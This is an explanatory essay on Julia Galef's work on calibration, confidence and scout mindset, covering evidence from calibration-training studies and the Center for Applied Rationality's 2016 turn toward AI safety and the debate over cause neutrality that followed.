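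*How the equivalent bet test actually works* explains a limit of the method. Choosing between imaginary bets turns a vague feeling about self-driving cars into a number but adds no evidence, so if the feeling is badly wrong, the number will be too.

Galef thinks that imagining a bet can correct some wishful thinking. In her Clearer Thinking interview, she describes a company that tells itself its servers are secure. She imagines that it has to hire a hacker and will lose $1,000 if the hacker gets in within five hours. Anyone who hesitates to take that bet was less sure than they thought. The bet helps partly because money is at stake and partly because people have to say what "secure" would mean in practice.

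### Spock's record

Galef tested the calibration of Spock, the supposedly logical science officer in *Star Trek*. She searched all the transcripts she could find for words such as "odds", "probably" and "definitely", and recorded whether each of his predictions came true. Things he called "impossible" happened 83% of the time. Jackson reports in *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality* that, in general, the more confident Spock was that something would happen, the less likely it was to happen. Galef also complains that Spock never learns from his mistakes. When people don't behave as he predicted, he concludes that they should have.

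*In Defence of Spock*, a tongue-in-cheek reply, points out that television shows only the exciting cases. Spock may correctly call thousands of things impossible on uneventful days that never become episodes. One commenter answered that the dramatic predictions are the ones that matter, and that someone who correctly forecasts 365 sunrises but gets one asteroid impact wrong is a bad forecaster.

Both arguments rely on Spock's predictions, but scriptwriters decided which of them came true based on what the plot needed. If a character announces that escape is impossible, the audience can expect an escape. The tally is therefore good evidence about how *Star Trek* portrays logic, which was Galef's main point, but no evidence about whether logical people are badly calibrated. The same method can be used to check a real pundit's record, as long as you count the dull predictions too.

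### Can you persuade people without being certain?

Galef distinguishes epistemic confidence, which is how sure you are that something is true, from social confidence, which is how self-assured you seem. Social confidence depends on things like posture, tone of voice and willingness to speak up, and she claims that persuasiveness comes mostly from it. She used to believe, as many people do, that being well calibrated hurts leaders because nobody follows a person who says "I'm 30% sure". She now argues that this view mixes up the two kinds of confidence.

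In an article carried by NBC Bay Area, Galef describes two studies. In the first, from 2012, researchers filmed university students working in small groups and asked other people to rate how capable each student seemed. The ratings depended mostly on how much the students joined in and how relaxed they looked, and hardly at all on how certain they said they were. This study can't rule out that the talkative students really were more capable. The second partly addresses that problem, because the researchers trained actors to combine different levels of stated certainty with a more or less confident manner. Again, eye contact, an even voice and decisive gestures mattered most.

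Unlike the two experiments, Galef's example of Jeff Bezos involves people risking money on what the speaker said. Bezos estimated Amazon's chance of success at 30% by starting from the roughly 10% of internet start-ups that he thought succeeded and adjusting upwards for his own abilities and idea. He then told potential investors that there was a 70% chance they would lose everything. Some invested anyway, and Galef found that they cited his energy, passion and grasp of the market as their reasons. John Doerr, a venture capitalist, said he wanted to be in business with Bezos from the moment Bezos came bounding down the stairs.

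But Galef collected these comments from people who said yes. Her sample excludes anyone who heard "70%" and left, so we can't tell from the comments how much money his honesty cost him.

How people express uncertainty probably matters as well. *Book Review*, a chapter-by-chapter account of *The Scout Mindset*, describes Galef's distinction between a doctor who sounds ignorant because she says "I've never seen this before" and one who explains why a patient's risk is hard to determine. The second doctor sounds like an expert on an uncertain subject, especially if she also gives an estimate and a plan.

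### Founders who expected to fail

Bezos also had to motivate himself, and so did Elon Musk, who gave Tesla and SpaceX each about a 10% chance of success. Galef explains their motivation by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays $1,000 if you roll a six and loses $1 if you don't will probably lose, but it gains about $166 a roll on average. Both founders thought success would be enormously valuable and failure bearable. Musk expected that even if Tesla failed, it would show people that electric cars needn't be like golf carts.

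Musk had said for years that he might fail, but a former colleague still described him as someone who "literally cannot conceive of failing". This fits Galef's view that people notice a speaker's manner more than the odds the speaker gives.

Musk's case has the same weakness as Bezos's, since Galef chose both from among founders who succeeded. To find out how realistic founders do on average, researchers would have to ask many founders for their odds at the start and follow all of them, including those who said "30%" and later quit. *Book Review* makes a similar complaint about the book's story of Steven Callahan, who survived a shipwreck by keeping a clear head, because other sailors may have done exactly what he did and died.

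Selection also makes it hard to judge whether Musk was well calibrated. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, suggested that Musk had been underconfident, since two independent successes at 10% odds each would happen only one time in a hundred, and Galef was inclined to agree. Smus raises the same question in *The Scout Mindset by Julia Galef*. But if a thousand people each started two companies, and each company had a true 10% chance of success, about ten people would succeed twice, and they would be the ones interviewed about their estimates.

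Judging Musk's predictions also requires knowing what he meant by success. For SpaceX he meant reaching orbit, which clearly happened, but Galef doesn't know what he meant for Tesla. When Clearer Thinking audited Musk's predictions, it left out those without a deadline, because such a prediction can come true but can never turn out false.

### Can people learn calibration?

Most people could be better calibrated, including people whose jobs depend on judging uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10%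 chance were true 32% of the time. Almost all the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain throughout.

An experiment in the same study found that two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. But two minutes is probably only enough time to learn to be less certain. That lesson would have made the Canadian analysts worse calibrated, because they were already underconfident. The two groups may have differed because the officials were answering a quick survey, while the Canadians were writing forecasts as part of their job.

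The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 with funding from the US intelligence community. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training or a control group and asked them 100 to 150 questions a year about world events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates (how often similar things have happened before), updating on new evidence, and common biases. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the control group, consistently across the four years. A 10% improvement would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18.

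The gain is modest but impressive for an hour's work, especially as it showed up in forecasts people made over the following months. Better Brier scores could come from calibration, resolution or both. Mellers et al., who analysed the first two years, found that training improved both, as did working in teams and grouping the top forecasters together. Forecasters in the tournament were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points on average, and training and teamwork together brought this down to 1. They were volunteers who spent months forecasting, and most had graduate degrees, so the results may not hold for everyone.

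A smaller 2024 study is closer to CFAR's game. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Under half an hour of the app's harder training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The training was generic, so this is some evidence that practice in one area helps in another. But the researchers matched students on measured characteristics, so unmeasured differences could explain part of the small effect.

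Critch had hoped that calibration learned in one area would transfer to others. He reasoned that the feeling of being sure is much the same whatever we are predicting, so a person who learns how often their "70% feeling" is right could use that knowledge anywhere. He invited social scientists to test this. Galef is more cautious. She says a couple of hours' practice makes most people very well calibrated within one area, but the skill carries over only partially to others.

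Confidence is harder to calibrate for personal decisions than for football, because the feedback is so poor. Someone who takes a job never finds out how the job they turned down would have gone. Big decisions are also rare. Suppose a person feels 80% sure about such decisions but is right only 60% of the time. They would need to record about 36 of them to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and few people change careers or move countries that often.

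One way round this is to practise on smaller predictions about your own life that can be checked within months. Smus writes down a set every New Year and checks his calibration at the end of the year. Unlike trivia questions, predictions like "I will finish the report by March" at least involve the person's own hopes. If Galef is right that the main obstacle to good judgement is wanting something to be true, a trivia quiz trains people without that obstacle, and the tournaments mostly did the same. None of these experiments tested whether trained people were better calibrated about their own marriages, businesses or health.

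## Whom rationality training is for: the public or AI safety

CFAR's workshops were small, so it had to choose who should attend. In its early years it presented itself as more or less cause-neutral, meaning that it taught reasoning without favouring any one problem to apply it to. In December 2016, the last month of Galef's presidency, CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people working on AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. Galef later hosted dinners about a variety of disputed questions, and then wrote a book for general readers.

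### Why CFAR chose AI safety

Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, started from the view that general artificial intelligence will matter enormously if anyone builds it. She thought that poor collective thinking was holding back work on making it safe more than a shortage of supporters was. Someone who believes AI is dangerous without knowing the reasoning adds to the number of supporters but can't help tell a good safety plan from a bad one.

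CFAR would therefore try to improve how people think, both alone and together, among the fairly small number tackling existential risks (those that could destroy humanity's future). Salamon had in mind AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works in a subject as confusing as AI safety.

Salamon's slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". Signal-boosting means passing on a message so that more people hear it, and a Brier score measures how accurate someone's predictions are. She meant that making people's predictions more accurate is better than promoting almost any particular view. When readers pointed out in the replies to *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that lower Brier scores are better, so nobody should want to boost them, she said the slogan was just a pun.

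The general workshops would continue, and CFAR expected to spend about as much time developing them as before. It valued having an independent community of people interested in rationality, and it still needed the fees.

One reader asked whether people who know a lot about AI are likely to lack rationality. Another replied with a story about Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist known for his work on biases, who was writing a school textbook on judgement with a team of experts. He asked each of them how long it would take, and they all guessed around two years. He then asked one of them how similar teams had done, and learned that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The story shows that experts can make basic errors even about their own subject. It is also awkward for CFAR, because Kahneman had helped discover this error and still made it.

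### The case for cause neutrality

Many of the critics agreed with Salamon that AI safety was important. Several told her that CFAR should stay neutral for that reason, so that it could attract people who would be put off by an explicit focus on AI, she reported in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*.

Some worried that if CFAR existed to help AI safety, its students might feel they were supposed to end up caring about AI safety, and might adopt the view without thinking it through. CFAR would then be producing the shallow supporters that Salamon said the field didn't need.

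Salamon replied by promising that CFAR would give participants all the information they would want, including information its staff thought misleading. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint, and would do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". A reader illustrated the first promise with a social democrat, Alice, whose libertarian friend Bob asks her about a government policy. Alice is tempted to tell Bob only what supports her side, but under CFAR's rule she would tell him everything relevant, including the facts a libertarian would find most persuasive.

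These are good rules, but they are better at addressing information than social pressure. Someone who spends four days in a house where nearly everyone worries about AI can hear every counterargument and still notice which opinion makes it easier to fit in. Galef thinks belonging is one of the rewards that keep people in soldier mindset.

Another objection was that focusing on AI safety would damage CFAR's methods. A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended a CFAR minicamp in 2011 argued that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to keep the techniques that supported that worry and drop the rest. The lawyer added that such people might also think alike in other ways, so CFAR would miss techniques that a different sort of person might invent.

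The blogger Ozy made the same point with an analogy, which readers discussed in *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*. In the analogy, a rationality organisation decides to focus on deworming, a cheap treatment for children with parasites. It runs a trial class on how to read scientific studies and finds that students come out less enthusiastic about deworming. Perhaps the staff should wonder whether deworming works as well as everyone thought, but they could easily conclude that learning to read studies makes people less rational, and cancel the class.

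One reply was that an organisation that made such a basic mistake would be failing at rationality anyway. That is true but not very reassuring, because the staff would think they had good reasons to cancel the class.

A better reply is that working on a hard problem can improve the methods. A commenter who knew Salamon's thinking speculated that CFAR had struggled to teach accurate belief because most people have little use for it in daily life. To develop good techniques for weighing thin evidence, you need people whose work depends on doing so, and AI safety has plenty of them.

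But AI safety gives them little feedback. People can learn calibration from trivia questions because they find out within minutes whether they were right. The lawyer compared AI safety with global warming, where anybody can look up the average temperature, and with nuclear proliferation, where a campaigner who hasn't secured a single warhead in ten years knows that something is wrong. Someone working on AI risk has no such number to check. And if CFAR trained most of the leading experts, fewer outsiders could tell it that it was failing.

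The most immediate effect was lost trust. One person who had loved a workshop that May wrote that they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate, "or at least pretends to be separate", from MIRI, the AI-risk institute it grew out of. They were sceptical of MIRI's work and didn't want friends to associate them with it. The lawyer expected to stop donating. Another donor, who had long suspected that CFAR favoured certain causes, refused to give "even 1 cent" and offered to fund a neutral replacement.

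CFAR would hardly have solved this problem by merely calling itself neutral. If its leaders already thought AI was the most important cause, keeping quiet about it would have misled the people who wanted a neutral organisation. Even Ozy thought it was better for CFAR to be open about AI safety if that had been its aim.

Some critics wanted real neutrality, through a second organisation or a divided programme. The lawyer suggested that CFAR devote half its effort to AI researchers and half to everyone else, and thought that raising the researchers' share from half to all would increase the risk from AI, because CFAR would discover fewer techniques. Salamon doubted that there was enough money or staff for a good separate rationality organisation, and thought CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality evenly.

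Defenders of the focus argued that people can plan together more easily when each knows the others are committed to AI safety. They pointed to the Future of Life Institute, whose founders Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had both attended CFAR workshops. A conference the institute organised helped persuade Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. This impressive result shows that rationality workshops can help AI safety, but CFAR achieved it while presenting itself as neutral. If anything, it supports the critics, who said that neutral workshops would bring in useful people.

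### Double crux and the Update Project

In the same exchange about separate organisations, Salamon announced that Galef would launch "a small spinoff organization called Convergence". It would bring effective altruists together with people in fields such as technology and academia to talk through their disagreements. CFAR would oversee the spinoff for the time being, but the spinoff "will not have opinions on AI". Convergence was almost certainly an early name for the Update Project, which Galef announced the following February and which the Long Now Foundation lists her as having founded.

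The conversations were to use double crux, a method CFAR had developed. A crux is a belief that your opinion depends on, so if you changed your mind about it, you would change your opinion too. In a double crux, two people who disagree look for a belief that is a crux for both of them.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Galef used the example of whether it is all right to eat animals. Suppose Ann eats chicken because she thinks chickens can't suffer, and Ben refuses to because he thinks they can. Whether chickens can suffer is a double crux, because Ann would stop eating them if she learned that they can, and Ben would start if he learned that they can't. They can now look into that question instead of arguing about meat in general.

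But Ben may object to keeping any animal in a cage, whatever it feels. Then the question of suffering is a crux only for Ann, and settling it wouldn't change Ben's mind. So they have to keep looking for a crux they share. They could ask whether Ben would still object to the cage if the chicken were just as happy inside it. If he hesitates, suffering may matter to him after all.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Galef, suspected that real disagreements rarely work like this. He said people build their picture of the world from thousands of small experiences, and no single one determines it. Galef largely agreed. She said it was rare to find one belief that would completely reverse both people's views, and that CFAR taught the simple case for the same reason economics teachers use simplified examples.

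What she usually found was several partial cruxes. At one of her dinners, a guest argued that technology companies were doing serious harm by keeping people hooked on their devices. Galef doubted the research linking apps to depression, and said that solid evidence would make her far more worried. That was a factual crux. The two of them also disagreed about what counts as harm. Galef thought that if people knew how much time they spent on an app and how it affected them, and still didn't want to cut down, she couldn't say that the app was hurting them. The other guest thought technology had shaped people so thoroughly that their own approval proved nothing. No study of apps and depression would settle that part. (Later in the interview Wiblin called Twitter dystopian and admitted to reading it every day, and Galef told him that he was evidence against her view.)

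By then Galef had changed the aim of double crux. CFAR presented it as a way to reach agreement, but she had come to think that people do better if they only try to understand each other's models (their pictures of how something works) and where those models differ. Someone who is trying to persuade you tends to miss why you believe what you believe, and offers arguments unrelated to your reasons. Galef even suspected that trying to understand people changes more minds than trying to persuade them. She had no experiment to support this and said that the project was far from a randomised trial.

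AI was one of several topics. Galef listed examples of questions on which thoughtful people disagree, including whether superintelligent AI is coming and how it would turn out, what to do about San Francisco's housing crisis, and whether ending mass incarceration is feasible or desirable. Experts on different sides talked over dinner with guests from technology, finance, government and the media. She hoped that within five years there would be a loose community of about a hundred influential people who had heard the best arguments on the world's twelve most important issues and revised some of their views.

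So Galef was not choosing the public over an elite in 2017 either. *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* promised training for a few people "in an unusually good position to help the world", and her hundred dinner guests would fit that description pretty well. But CFAR had decided which problem mattered most before it chose its students, while Galef wanted her guests to compare the problems for themselves.

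### Writing for everybody else

Galef reached a wider public through her podcast, her talk on scout mindset and then her book. In 2017 a typical episode of *Rationally Speaking* had about 35,000 listeners. According to her publisher, Penguin Random House, more than four million people have viewed the talk. CFAR would have needed well over a thousand workshops to reach as many people as one episode, though an hour of listening is much less training than four days of classes.

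Galef told Wiblin that part of a book's appeal is that it gives an idea a name. People who have never read *Guns, Germs, and Steel* know roughly what it argues and can talk about it. She also wanted to make it normal to ask what would change your mind, and a norm needs more than a few dozen people to follow it. She thought politicians neglect accuracy mainly because nobody rewards them for being accurate. Training them wouldn't change that, but voters might if they came to admire accuracy.

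None of this means that Galef rejected AI safety. Penguin Random House describes her as an adviser to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Her dinners were part-time contract work for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, although she joked that contractors get so little vetting that she had come in "under the radar". She told Wiblin that she might drop her general work on reasoning if one global catastrophe came to seem likely and imminent, and work on that risk instead. She saw better thinking as useful in many possible futures, but admitted that its connection to any particular benefit was very indirect.

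Galef also did not think that every movement should seek a mass audience. In the same interview she wondered whether effective altruism was growing too fast. She said that a political movement needs as many votes and donations as it can get, while a scientific community has to be selective about its members to maintain its standards, and that effective altruism is somewhere between the two.

### How much did CFAR change?

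CFAR had been moving toward AI safety for years before the announcement, though critics discussed it as a change of direction. At a 2014 effective altruism conference, CFAR's staff said they looked for people with some mix of rationality, altruism and competence, hoping these qualities would spread to the other participants and produce people able to solve the world's big problems. CFAR had also already run workshops for machine learning researchers and on AI safety strategy. Open Philanthropy made its grant in July 2016, five months before the announcement, largely because CFAR's workshops brought talented people into effective altruism and work on AI risk.

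Salamon resisted the idea that CFAR had simply switched its focus to AI. In *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Zolayvar (2016) invited people to discuss the claim that CFAR had been neutral and had now partly turned to AI. Salamon asked for a "wrong question button". Her own formula for its purpose was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and she admitted that she hadn't worked out how to put it clearly. The idea is sensible, though the phrase sounds contradictory. People who reason only to reach a useful conclusion about AI will reason badly, so even someone who cares mostly about AI has grounds to teach rationality for its own sake.

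In 2022 Salamon wrote that CFAR had always served small groups likely to have a large impact, and called Galef's book the "notable exception". In December 2025 she wrote that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people concerned about AI risk. These donations gave CFAR a financial reason to favour AI safety even while it described itself as neutral. Salamon also criticised the way CFAR had valued its workshop guests.

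But not everyone inside CFAR had understood it that way. In a footnote to her December 2016 follow-up, Salamon wrote that Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith had joined in 2012 "with the intention to create a cause-neutral rationality organization". She said she had "goofed this up", more through poor planning than deviousness. The announcement therefore seems to have changed how CFAR described itself more than what it did day to day. It was still a loss for anyone who had given money or years of work to a neutral organisation.

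### Did the AI focus lead Galef to leave?

Salamon's footnote is the strongest evidence that CFAR's change of aim might have led Galef to leave. Galef had wanted a neutral organisation, and CFAR was giving up neutrality just as she stepped down. But the footnote covers only what Galef expected when she joined, and Salamon didn't say that Galef left because she was disappointed.

The plans for Convergence, however, suggest that Galef and CFAR had not fallen out badly over AI, since her new project was to start under CFAR's oversight. They also remained on good enough terms for CFAR to list *The Scout Mindset* among the recommended writing on its website and describe Galef as a cofounder.

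A staff member who had been at CFAR since 2012 later explained why so many of the early team had left, but declined to discuss individuals. Some were burnt out or felt they had learned what they could. Others were excited about new projects, while CFAR wanted to stick fairly narrowly to workshops. Galef did have new projects, but the explanation was about the group and may not apply to her.

Galef told Wiblin that her career changes had come mostly from doubts about how well people in a field could know things. She had left political science, economics and urban design partly because she found them not rigorous enough. She didn't list CFAR among them, and when she described her new work she didn't give CFAR's focus on AI as a reason for leaving. That focus may have made it easier for her to leave, but neither she nor Salamon has said publicly that it did.
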